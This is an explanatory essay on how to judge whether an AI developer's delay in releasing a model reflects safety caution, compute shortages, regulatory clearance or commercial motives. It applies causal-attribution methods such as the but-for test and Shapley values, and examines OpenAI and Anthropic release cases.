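# How to tell whether AI capabilities are withheld on purpose or held up by shortages

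## How an AI capability reaches users and what can hold it up

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build large AI models and sell access to them. Their main products are language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. A developer usually has a new capability for some time before outsiders can use it. The developer may release a model months after finishing it, offer it only to selected customers, or limit how much each customer can use.

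Outsiders often cannot tell why a capability has not been released. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced skills relevant to cyberattacks, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). An observer could attribute such a delay to caution, a lack of computing power or commercial timing. Withholding means not offering a capability that the developer has and could supply, so a developer that lacks the chips to supply it is not withholding it, even if customers see the same notice in either case.

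### The stages of release

The first stage is training, which requires compute, data, electricity and researchers who know which experiments to try. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use both to make models and to run them. A training run can last weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail, as Anthropic warned investors in the revised prospectus for its planned share sale, which Financial Express summarised in *Anthropic IPO*. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax and found that final training runs took a small share of research spending on compute at all three. Experiments take much of the rest, so a shortage of chips can delay a model before anyone has begun to train it. To outsiders, a delay at this stage looks like a longer gap since the last model, or a promised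 date that passes without comment.

Next, staff and sometimes outside specialists test what the finished model can do and try to make it misbehave. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities call for which precautions. They may also build safeguard classifiers, programs that check requests or answers and block or reroute the risky ones. This stage takes time, skilled people and some compute, all of which are scarce. OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Such long testing periods may become harder to keep. Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing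 lists 93 pages of risks*. The public learns about most of this work afterwards from the system card, the document a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and risks.

Testing overlaps with internal deployment, the developer's use of a model in its own work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, apply the term to systems that only the developing organisation can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition as too narrow, because a model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, raises much the same concerns whether or not customers also have it. The wider definition is more useful for judging a delay, because it separates whether staff are using a model from whether customers are, and an assessor has to establish both.

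Developers need compute to deploy a model internally, but very little permission. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, signed in September and December 2025, address internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that both leave the key word "extensively" undefined. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers must submit the detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper also point out that outsiders can learn about a released model from user reports, press coverage and researchers' analyses, none of which internal use produces. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that companies apparently used internally before release, and notes that some models may never be released. Outsiders therefore usually have to work out later when a wait began, from whatever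 the developer chooses to disclose.

With restricted access, the developer lets in only customers it has vetted, often for stated uses. It needs a vetting procedure, contracts, working safeguards, enough chips for a small group and, in some cases, a government's consent. This is the first stage at which a delay is plainly visible, because the model has a name and published test scores but customers have to apply to use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats gradual and gated release as strategies that a developer can match to the level of risk. These strategies also suit a developer that doesn't have the capacity to serve everyone.

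General availability means that any paying customer can use the model. The main requirement at this stage is serving capacity, the compute available for answering users' requests. A developer that runs short of it can release a model to everyone but limit its use, either through rate limits (caps on how much a customer may use in a given period) or by offering it only on the most expensive plan. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described such a shortage in April 2026, when Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

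### Why every answer uses compute

Ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing per extra use, but a language model needs chips to do new work for every answer. The model handles text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. A thousand tokens of English come to roughly 750 words. The model writes one token at a time, and each takes a new round of arithmetic involving billions of the model's internal numbers. Answering a short question may take a few hundred tokens, while working for hours on a programming task can take millions.

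Developers usually charge business customers per million tokens, with a lower price for the text a customer sends than for the text the model writes. If the prices are $5 and $25, a request with a 20,000-token document and a 2,000-token answer costs 10 cents for the document and 5 cents for the answer. People on monthly subscriptions don't see this calculation, but it underlies their rate limits.

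The price of an answer is a poor guide to what it costs the developer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Prices also change quickly. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September.

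Training also processes tokens, and it uses more compute for each one than serving users does. An older Epoch AI post, *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, compares the two. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Models of that period were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token took about three times as much compute as serving one. One training run therefore took as much compute as serving 30 trillion tokens, close to a year of OpenAI's output. The figures are out of date and leave out experiments, but they show why neither training nor serving is negligible compared with the other.

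Much of this work can run on the same chips. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* in May 2026 that the company uses three families of chips interchangeably to develop models, run them for its employees and serve customers (Sozai's transcript, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). He said Anthropic will not let the compute for model development fall below a certain level, even when that makes it harder to serve customers. He added that if employees stopped using the models, the company could use the freed compute to earn billions of dollars in revenue.

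Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware put the share that went on serving paying customers at 27 percent at most. Training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025. Anthropic also told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute it has available. Both can be true, because customers get what remains after the company has set aside compute for its other work. But this weakens the claim "we do not have the chips", because part of the shortage follows from the company's decision about where the chips go. There is a business reason to protect research. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less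 than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so a developer that cut its research budget to serve today's customers might have little to sell them next year.

A developer also cannot quickly end a compute shortage by buying more. Anthropic links its 2026 results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and the short-term compute it buys when demand exceeds that capacity typically costs more per unit. Its cloud suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell competing AI products, and Anthropic has warned that they could put their own compute needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

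### Five candidate causes

Safety is the reason developers are proudest to give for withholding a capability. The company judges that a model could do serious harm, or that the safeguards are not ready, and holds it back or limits who can use it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will spot every capability it ought to restrict. It also conceded that its safety measures could slow its progress against rivals that do without them. A real safety decision may therefore put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, which is one sign to look for.

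In a shortage of serving capacity, the developer has a model it wants to sell but too few chips to run it for everyone who would pay. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said a developer in that position can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere. Usage limits and delays for new customers are easy to mistake for caution.

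A shortage of chips or data for training causes delays earlier. The model does not exist yet, or is weaker than the developer planned, so there is nothing to withhold. Outsiders tend to overlook this when they assume that a laboratory that has been silent for a long time must be holding back a remarkable model.

Missing regulatory clearance means that a government has not given permission to release the model. The law may require that permission, or officials may only have let the company know that they expect to be asked. Either can delay a model that is otherwise ready. If only one government has yet to give permission, the model may already be on sale in other countries.

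The last possible cause of a delay is a commercial choice. A model may cost so much to run that few customers would pay a profitable price for it, or a developer may prefer to save it for the customers who pay most. Pressure on margins can also encourage a release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that the company's huge cloud commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed. A developer that has to pay fixed bills while its chips sit idle has a strong reason to release a model.

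Another commercial motive for withholding a strong model is the fear that rivals will train a cheaper one on its answers, a technique called distillation. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to leave their largest models unreleased for this reason as well as the expense, and to distil them privately into the cheaper models they sell. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. These are forecasts from a small group, and participants also named pressures towards release, including the need for revenue and a culture of boasting. The forecasts show that insiders find the motive plausible, but they don't establish whether it held back any particular model.

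Several of these causes can affect the same model at once. An ordinary engineering failure falls under none of the five, and an assessor should rule it out before inferring that a capability was withheld on purpose.

### Who needs the answer

A customer planning next year's purchases needs to know what would end the delay. If chips are short, it makes sense to reserve capacity early, spread work across several suppliers or wait for a new data centre to open. If the capability is withheld for safety reasons, spending more will help much less, and the customer would do better to apply for vetted access and show that its own controls are sound, or to plan around a weaker model. If a government still has to give permission, the customer needs to follow that government's timetable.

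The cause of a delay determines which problem a regulator faces. If a model is being held back because it is dangerous, the regulator can ask for the evidence of danger and what the company's own staff are doing with the model in the meantime. If the cause is a shortage, the relevant issues are power supply, planning permission and chips. If a company is holding a product back to keep prices up or rivals out, the matter may belong with the competition authority. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that European rules oblige developers to give their reasons for deploying a model. That obligation doesn't cover a decision to wait, so a regulator who wants the reasons for waiting will have to ask for them.

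A dispute can reach court when someone has relied on a company's stated reason for a delay. A customer may argue that the company sold a level of service it knew it could not provide, and a shareholder may argue that it presented a shortage as caution. The company's legal form can also matter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Under that duty, giving up revenue for safety is easier to defend than giving a false reason for a delay.

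Investors use the same delay to forecast revenue. Unmet demand turns into sales once the chips arrive, so Morningstar's analyst wanted to know how much of Anthropic's 2027 and 2028 capacity was under contract, how much was under construction and when it would have power. But revenue that a company forgoes for safety may never come. The forecast matters because by 30 September 2026 Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, while its customers remained free to cut their usage.

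Researchers who track safety promises want to know whether a company keeps its word when doing so is expensive. A developer that holds back a model gives them some evidence if it could have sold the model, but none if it had no chips to run it, whatever it announced. Most of the facts needed to tell these cases apart are inside the company. METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic has also proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that developers report how they allocate compute. Its first figures, which Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, put safety work at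 about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Researchers can check the company's later reports against that number, but they cannot tell from it how many chips were free to serve customers when a given model stayed unreleased.

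## What it means to name the cause of a delay

Before looking for a cause, an assessor should write down which capability was late, for which users, between which dates, and when those users could otherwise have expected it. The question "Why is the company holding back its new model?" specifies none of this. On the same day, a developer's staff may be using a model while a few vetted customers pay for it and everyone else waits, and each group's wait can have a different cause.

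Suppose a developer finishes a model in week 0, releases it to forty vetted companies in week 6, and releases it to all paying customers in week 14. The first release had to wait for a government's clearance, but the forty companies need few chips, and the developer trusts them enough to give them access before its safeguards are complete. The public release also needed enough chips and complete safeguards. Two people can therefore disagree about what caused "the delay" even though each is right about a different group.

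Philosophers have good reasons to be careful about how causal claims are worded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes an example from Jonathan Bennett, in which rain in December postpones a forest fire from January to February. Few people would call the rain a cause of the fire, but most would accept that it caused the fire's delay. Jonathan Schaffer, whose account Weber and De Bal discuss, goes further and treats every causal claim as a comparison, in which one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. For the forty companies, the answer to "Why forty rather than none?" is that clearance came through, while the answer to "Why forty rather than everyone?" involves chips and safeguards.

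The expected date is usually the hardest item to fill in. *Sharing delay costs in stochastic projects* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and Costa, 2024) points out that lateness is clear only when a project has planned durations. If a task's length is uncertain, a result in the 99th percentile is plainly late, but it is hard to tell whether one in the 56th is. In the paper's example, two tasks run in parallel and each takes 7 days, one more than the project allows. Both average 5 days, but the first can take from 0 to 10 days and the second from 2 to 8. Because the first could easily have run much later than it did, the paper's rule assigns about 68 percent of the overrun to the second. AI developers rarely publish a planned date, so an assessor has to infer a normal range from earlier releases. For example, a wait of fourteen weeks is short compared with the six months that OpenAI spent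 on safety work for GPT-4.

### The latest date sets the release

Suppose that clearance arrives in week 6, enough serving capacity for all customers in week 10, and finished safeguards in week 14. Without these three obstacles the model would have gone on sale in week 0. The developer needs all three, so the release date is the latest of the three readiness dates:

release = max(6, 10, 14) = week 14

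This latest-date model (a simplified description, not an AI system) has the same form as a standard example in the theory of causation. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start, and represents the fire as the maximum of the two. In the release example, any one unfinished item is enough to keep the product off the market. An assessor can add another number to the brackets for a commercial launch date or an engineering repair.

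The usual way to find a cause is the but-for test, which checks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English-speaking tort and criminal law. To apply it to a delay, the assessor removes one obstacle and works out the release date again. Without the safeguards delay, the developer would have released the model in week 10, when the chips arrived, instead of week 14. Removing only the capacity delay or only the clearance delay would leave the release in week 14. The but-for test therefore attributes 4 weeks of the delay to safeguards, even though they took 14 weeks, and none to the other two obstacles.

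This developer could not have supplied the public before week 10, so it withheld the model only for the last 4 weeks of the delay. It lost sales because of its caution only in those weeks.

"Removing" an obstacle also needs a definition. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) discusses a cricket ground whose owner should have built a ten-foot wall but built a nine-foot one. A ball flies out more than ten feet up and hits someone. Without any cricket there would have been no injury, but the ball would still have cleared a ten-foot wall. Most legal scholars think courts make the second comparison, which removes only the fault and leaves the activity in place. An assessor can do the same with safeguards. If this developer normally spends 12 weeks on them, its extra caution delayed the release by 2 weeks, from week 12 to week 14. The 4-week figure is how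 much sooner customers would have had the model with no safeguards work at all.

### Sharing out all fourteen weeks

The but-for test accounts for only 4 of the 14 weeks. Something also caused the other 10, but the test doesn't attribute any of them to a single obstacle. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, argue that a cause can contribute to an outcome without being necessary for it. They measure its contribution with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint cost. *Computing Shapley values in the plane* (2018) describes adding the players in a random order and recording how much the total rises when each one joins. A player's share is the average of its increases over all possible orders.

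Here the players are the three obstacles, and the amount to divide among them is the delay in weeks. The obstacles can be added in six possible orders. If clearance comes first, it adds 6 weeks. If capacity comes next, it adds 4 weeks by moving the date from week 6 to week 10, and safeguards then add another 4 by moving it to week 14. If safeguards come first, they add all 14 weeks and the other two add nothing.

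| Order in which the obstacles join | Clearance | Capacity | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance, capacity, safeguards | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Clearance, safeguards, capacity | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Capacity, clearance, safeguards | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Capacity, safeguards, clearance | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Safeguards, clearance, capacity | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Safeguards, capacity, clearance | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| **Average** | **2** | **4** | **8** |

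A quicker method gives the same result. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, studied costs that depend only on the largest member of a group. Their case is known as the airport game, because a runway has to be long enough for the largest aircraft that uses it. All the aircraft share the cost of the first stretch, those that need more share the cost of the next, and the largest pays for the last stretch alone. For the delayed release, all three obstacles share the first 6 weeks, at 2 weeks each. Capacity and safeguards share the next 4 weeks, which adds 2 to each, and safeguards alone account for the last 4. The totals are again 2, 4 and 8 weeks.

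Halpern's paper also describes a "degree of responsibility", which produces these numbers week by week. It equals 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In week 3 of the example, two obstacles would have to disappear before the third made a difference, so each has responsibility 1/3. In week 8, capacity and safeguards have 1/2 each, and in week 12 safeguards have responsibility 1. Adding up the weeks gives 2, 4 and 8, so in this example the Shapley values reflect which obstacles were present each week.

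A customer or an official who wants to know what would have brought the release forward needs the but-for figure, because work on clearance alone would not have made it any earlier. The Shapley value suits people who have to divide a bill. For example, *Concurrent Delay Analysis via Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) applies it to late construction projects and uses each participant's actual finish date to split the damages among them, including subcontractors.

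But the Shapley shares depend heavily on how the assessor sets up the problem. Suppose the company lists its safeguards as two separate tasks, classifiers and outside testing, which both end in week 14. The shares become 1.5 weeks for clearance, about 2.8 for capacity and about 4.8 for each safety task. Safety's total rises from 8 weeks to nearly 9.7, although only the list has changed. Changing the baseline also changes the shares. If customers should have expected the model in week 5 instead of week 0, clearance's share falls from 2 weeks to a third of a week. In both cases the but-for figure for safeguards stays at 4 weeks, if the assessor removes the two safety tasks together. The but-for figure is therefore the better starting point for a dispute about withholding.

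### Two obstacles that end in the same week

The but-for test fails when either of two causes is sufficient on its own, which philosophers and lawyers call overdetermination. If the chips arrive in week 14 instead of week 10, capacity and safeguards are ready at the same time. Removing only the safeguards delay then saves no time because the developer still lacks chips, and removing only the capacity delay saves no time because the safeguards are unfinished. All three obstacles therefore score zero on the test, even though the model is fourteen weeks late.

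Ferey and Dehez discuss the classic legal version. Two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. A strict but-for test clears both people, because the house would have burned even if one of them had not started a fire. Courts do not accept that result. One replacement is the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Late chips alone would hold the release until week 14, and so would late safeguards, so both are causes of that date under this test. Clearance is not a cause, because it is ready in week 6. The Shapley value assigns 2 weeks of the delay to clearance and 6 each to capacity and safeguards.

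Lando and Schweizer show that the but-for test can also damage incentives in such cases. If two people each expect the other to be careless, they may have no reason to take care, since neither will be liable. Similarly, a company's safeguards manager and data centre manager can each correctly report that working faster would not have helped. To avoid this problem, an assessor should also consider what would have happened if obstacles were removed in pairs. With neither the capacity delay nor the safeguards delay, the developer would have released the model in week 6, eight weeks earlier.

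Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause the same problem because outsiders seldom know readiness dates to the week. If the chips arrive in week 13 and the safeguards in week 14, the but-for test attributes 1 week to safeguards and none to capacity. If the chips actually arrived in week 15, it attributes 1 week to capacity and none to safeguards. The Shapley value assigns both causes a large share in either case, with capacity going from 5.5 weeks to 7 and safeguards from 6.5 to 6. An assessor who is unsure of the dates can say that the two causes were too close to separate, or give a probability that each was the later one.

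### A sincere reason can change nothing

Suppose the dates were swapped, so that the safeguards were ready in week 10 and the chips in week 14. The company says it is delaying the model for safety, and its managers believe this. They would have waited until week 10 even if they had had enough chips earlier. But finishing the safeguards sooner would not have brought the release forward, because the chips would still have arrived in week 14. Safety was a sincere motive, but capacity was the binding constraint, meaning the obstacle that set the release date.

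The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on counterfactual theories describes a close parallel. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They obey the senior officer, so they move because of the major's order. The sergeant meant the order just as seriously, and the soldiers would have obeyed it if the major had kept silent.

Emails, board minutes and staff recollections can show what managers were worried about. To find what actually caused the delay (the binding constraint), an assessor needs the dates on which the chips, safeguards and clearance were ready. Evidence of worry does not prove that the worry delayed anything, because managers can be sincerely worried while a shortage of chips causes the delay. The motive and the constraint are easiest to tell apart when the supply of chips changes suddenly and the company has to decide whether to go on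 waiting.

The timing of the company's statement also matters. Halpern separates responsibility, which depends on what happened, from blame, which depends on what someone knew or should have known. In his example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has full responsibility for the death and the others have none, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A developer in week 2 similarly does not yet know which of its obstacles will last longest. If it says "We are waiting for the safeguards" then, that can be an honest forecast even if it turns out to be wrong. Saying it in week 12, two weeks after the safeguards were finished, is misleading.

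For these reasons, it makes sense to settle the causes first and judge the company's candour afterwards. The Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, similarly apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility, as Ferey and Dehez describe in a companion article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*.

### Causes that affect each other

So far the three dates have been independent, but in practice they often are not. For example, safeguard classifiers run on the same scarce chips as the model they protect. Suppose enough chips for a public launch would be ready in week 10 without classifiers, but in week 12 if classifiers run on every request. The safeguards are ready in week 14. Without the safeguards, there would be no classifiers to run and the chips would be ready in week 10, so the safeguards delay the launch by 4 weeks. An assessor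 who removes the safeguards but leaves the chip date at week 12 would count only 2 weeks.

Some obstacles also have to be cleared in order. A government may refuse to review a model until its safeguards are finished. If the review takes 6 weeks and begins in week 14, the release moves to week 20, and a faster review would now bring it forward. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues handle this by recording which activities must finish before others can start. The project then takes as long as its longest chain of activities. Before using the simple maximum, an assessor should therefore check whether the work ran side by side.

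The capacity left for a launch depends on the total taken by competing uses. In an example from Ferey and Dehez, three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a pond, and anything above 75 units kills the fish. Compute can work the same way. A developer might be able to launch a model only if its other work takes no more than 75 units, when research takes 50, an older chatbot 30 and the staff's own use 30. Cutting research would make room for the launch, but cutting only one of the others would not. The but-for test therefore identifies research as the cause, even though research by itself would have left enough room. The Shapley value assigns two-thirds of the responsibility to research and a sixth to each of the others. Attributing the delay only to a "shortage of chips" leaves out the developer's choice among these uses.

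A shortage can also make a company more cautious. If the chips will not arrive until week 10, the company can run safety tests until then without losing sales. Managers who would have stopped testing in week 8 if they had the chips may approve a longer programme, which then overruns to week 14. If the testing dates are held fixed, getting the chips earlier would not bring the release forward. But if the chips had been there from the start, the company would have run the shorter programme and released the model in week 8. The shortage therefore delayed the release by 6 weeks, because it led managers to extend the tests in good faith.

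Two assessors can agree on every date in this case and still name different causes, because one treats the length of the tests as fixed and the other does not. Halpern considers this kind of disagreement healthy because it leads the assessors to argue about which description fits the world better. If the same company released a comparable model when it had chips to spare, the length of those tests is a fair guide to how long it would have tested this one.

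## How far to trust what developers say

Most of the dates an assessor needs come from the company whose delay is in question. One way to weigh its statements is to ask what it would lose if they turned out to be false.

### What a false statement costs

The table starts with the cheapest kind of statement and ends with the most expensive.

| Kind of statement | What the developer risks if it is false | How outsiders could find out |
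|---|---|---|
| Interviews and social media posts | Usually a few days of embarrassment | Later events contradict it |
| Launch announcements | Complaints, refunds and consumer-protection claims | Customers see what they can actually use |
| System cards | Its standing with researchers, and fines in some places | Researchers repeat the tests |
| Safety frameworks written beforehand | The same, plus a public record of a broken promise | Anyone can compare the release with the rule |
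| Securities and court filings | Damages to investors, or penalties for misleading a court | Opposing lawyers demand internal documents |

A post can cost its writer money if investors trade on it. In 2018 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private. He and the company each paid $20 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US financial regulator. Court filings are written to win a case. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. A company in that position has a reason to make its losses look large, even if every figure it gives the court is true.

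Researchers can repeat many of the tests in a system card once they have the model. While it is withheld, they have to trust the reported results unless the developer has let outsiders test it.

A safety framework is good evidence if the developer wrote it before it knew what the model could do, because it could not have tailored the rules to justify withholding that model. But developers rewrite their frameworks. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it treated as level three, eight days after updating the policy. The new version set capability thresholds for level four but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that Anthropic had originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson called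 the 2023 text outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, complains more broadly that each company sets its own thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

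An assessor should therefore use the version of a developer's framework that was in force before the delay began. California's SB 53 makes this easier because large developers must now publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks. The state can also fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework or making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic took in that amount about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on revenue reported by Financial Express.

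### Leaks and anonymous sources

Leaks don't fit into this ranking, because an anonymous source usually loses nothing by being wrong. The source may be an employee who wants a model held back, an investor who wants a higher share price, or an official who wants credit for a decision. How far to trust a leak depends partly on whether the source could have known the fact first-hand and what they want to happen next.

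A leaked document is easier to judge than a leaked opinion because readers can sometimes check it against a published version. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) described Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters obtained about four weeks before the company published it. Readers could later compare the article with the public version, which kept the warning about existential risk. Anthropic declined to comment on the story, but this is weak evidence of anything because securities rules restrict what a company may say before an offering. Even its notice of 1 June 2026 announcing the confidential draft gave neither a price nor the number of shares.

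Some leaks are accidents. Obsolete reported that on the morning of the Opus 4 launch, TIME published an article about the model's safety level too early and briefly took it down, apparently because of a mix-up over time zones. Nobody had a motive to mislead, and the announcement confirmed the story within hours.

### A checklist for a stated reason

1. **Was the rule published before the event?** A threshold set months earlier is harder to dismiss as an excuse than one that appears with the delay.
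2. **Does the statement name a condition for release?** "When the new data centre opens" can turn out to be false. "When we are ready" cannot.
3. **Was access widened when that condition was met?** If the chips arrive and nothing changes, something else was holding the model back, at least by then.
4. **Does the wording cover general release or only present use?** A company that has "no plans for general availability" may still sell the model to vetted customers, use it internally or release a close successor under another name.
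5. **Who gains from being believed?** A motive to mislead does not make a statement false, but it raises the amount of other evidence needed.

OpenAI has given very different reasons for three of its delays, and the checklist gives a different result for each.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of English text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said OpenAI was withholding the full version because people might use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI published a much smaller model instead. A shortage of serving capacity cannot explain the decision, because people who download a model run it on their own computers. OpenAI had the full model and could have supplied it at almost no cost, so it withheld the model in the strict sense.

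OpenAI came closest to an earlier rule in its 2018 charter, where it predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. The idea was therefore older than GPT-2, but the passage was too general to determine which models to hold back. In February, OpenAI named no condition for release and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model and that it was not sure the decision was right.

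In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It published a version of its model about a quarter of the full size and shared the two larger ones with selected partners. It also listed the factors it had considered, including how easily people could use each size, how soon others might replicate it and whether there were signs of misuse. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the original stance. In August OpenAI published a third version, about half the full size.

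By then OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Its partners had found that the model's output could be as credible as New York Times articles, and five other groups had replicated the full model. OpenAI now said it would publish the full version in the coming months unless the smaller ones had adverse consequences. It published the full version in November.

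OpenAI widened access to GPT-2 much as it had said it would, which supports its account. The lack of misuse is harder to interpret. It could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, but the public had only the smaller versions at the time, and convincing machine-written text is hard to spot. The case is also poor evidence of what OpenAI would sacrifice for safety, since it had no commercial product until 2020.

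### GPT-4.5 and the open-weight model in 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had wanted to give it to Pro and Plus subscribers at the same time but was "out of GPUs", the chips that run the model. Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, got it that day. Altman said OpenAI would add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and then extend access to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. Plus subscribers began to get it on 5 March.

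A social media post is the easiest kind of statement to make, but this one named the missing resource and said when it would arrive. Subscribers could see within days whether access had widened. The price also suggests the model was expensive to run, since developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the rate for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time.

The scarcity explanation still deserves as much suspicion as a safety one. Outsiders saw access widen but did not see the chips arrive. The staggered launch gave people a reason to buy the more expensive plan, and a shortage caused by rapid growth makes a company look good while it is raising money for data centres. But a six-day wait brings in few upgrades, and OpenAI did what Altman had said it would, so a real shortage is the most likely cause.

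The third delay was to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In June 2025 Altman moved the launch from that month to later in the summer because OpenAI's researchers had done something unexpected that needed more time. On 11 July, a week before the planned launch, he postponed it again for more safety tests and gave no new date. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public. The company released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

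OpenAI published thresholds for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities in April, before either postponement. With the August release, it published a study in which its researchers trained the larger model to be as harmful as possible in those fields, and the model still stayed below the thresholds. Such a test is especially important for open-weight models, because outsiders can retrain them in the same way.

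But the first postponement had nothing to do with safety. On the day of the second, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight rival, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep improving its own model. OpenAI may also have wanted to launch it close to GPT-5, which came out two days later. The study is good evidence that the tests took place, but without their start and end dates, it cannot show that they were what held up the release.

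### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the US public, on 26 October 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if such a statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact, and they do not have to prove the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too unless they checked the contents with reasonable care. Many people therefore have a reason to remove claims the company cannot support.

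That liability applies to the version in force when the SEC lets the sale go ahead. Anthropic marked the October version as preliminary and open to change, and stated on the cover that the SEC has not judged its accuracy, so it makes sense to compare successive versions. The October version lacked third-quarter results, and some readers suspected Anthropic of hiding them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that 26 days was too short to prepare full accounts, and correctly predicted that they would appear in the next amendment. They included an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the previous quarter, so the suspicion was reasonable, even though lack of time explained the omission better.

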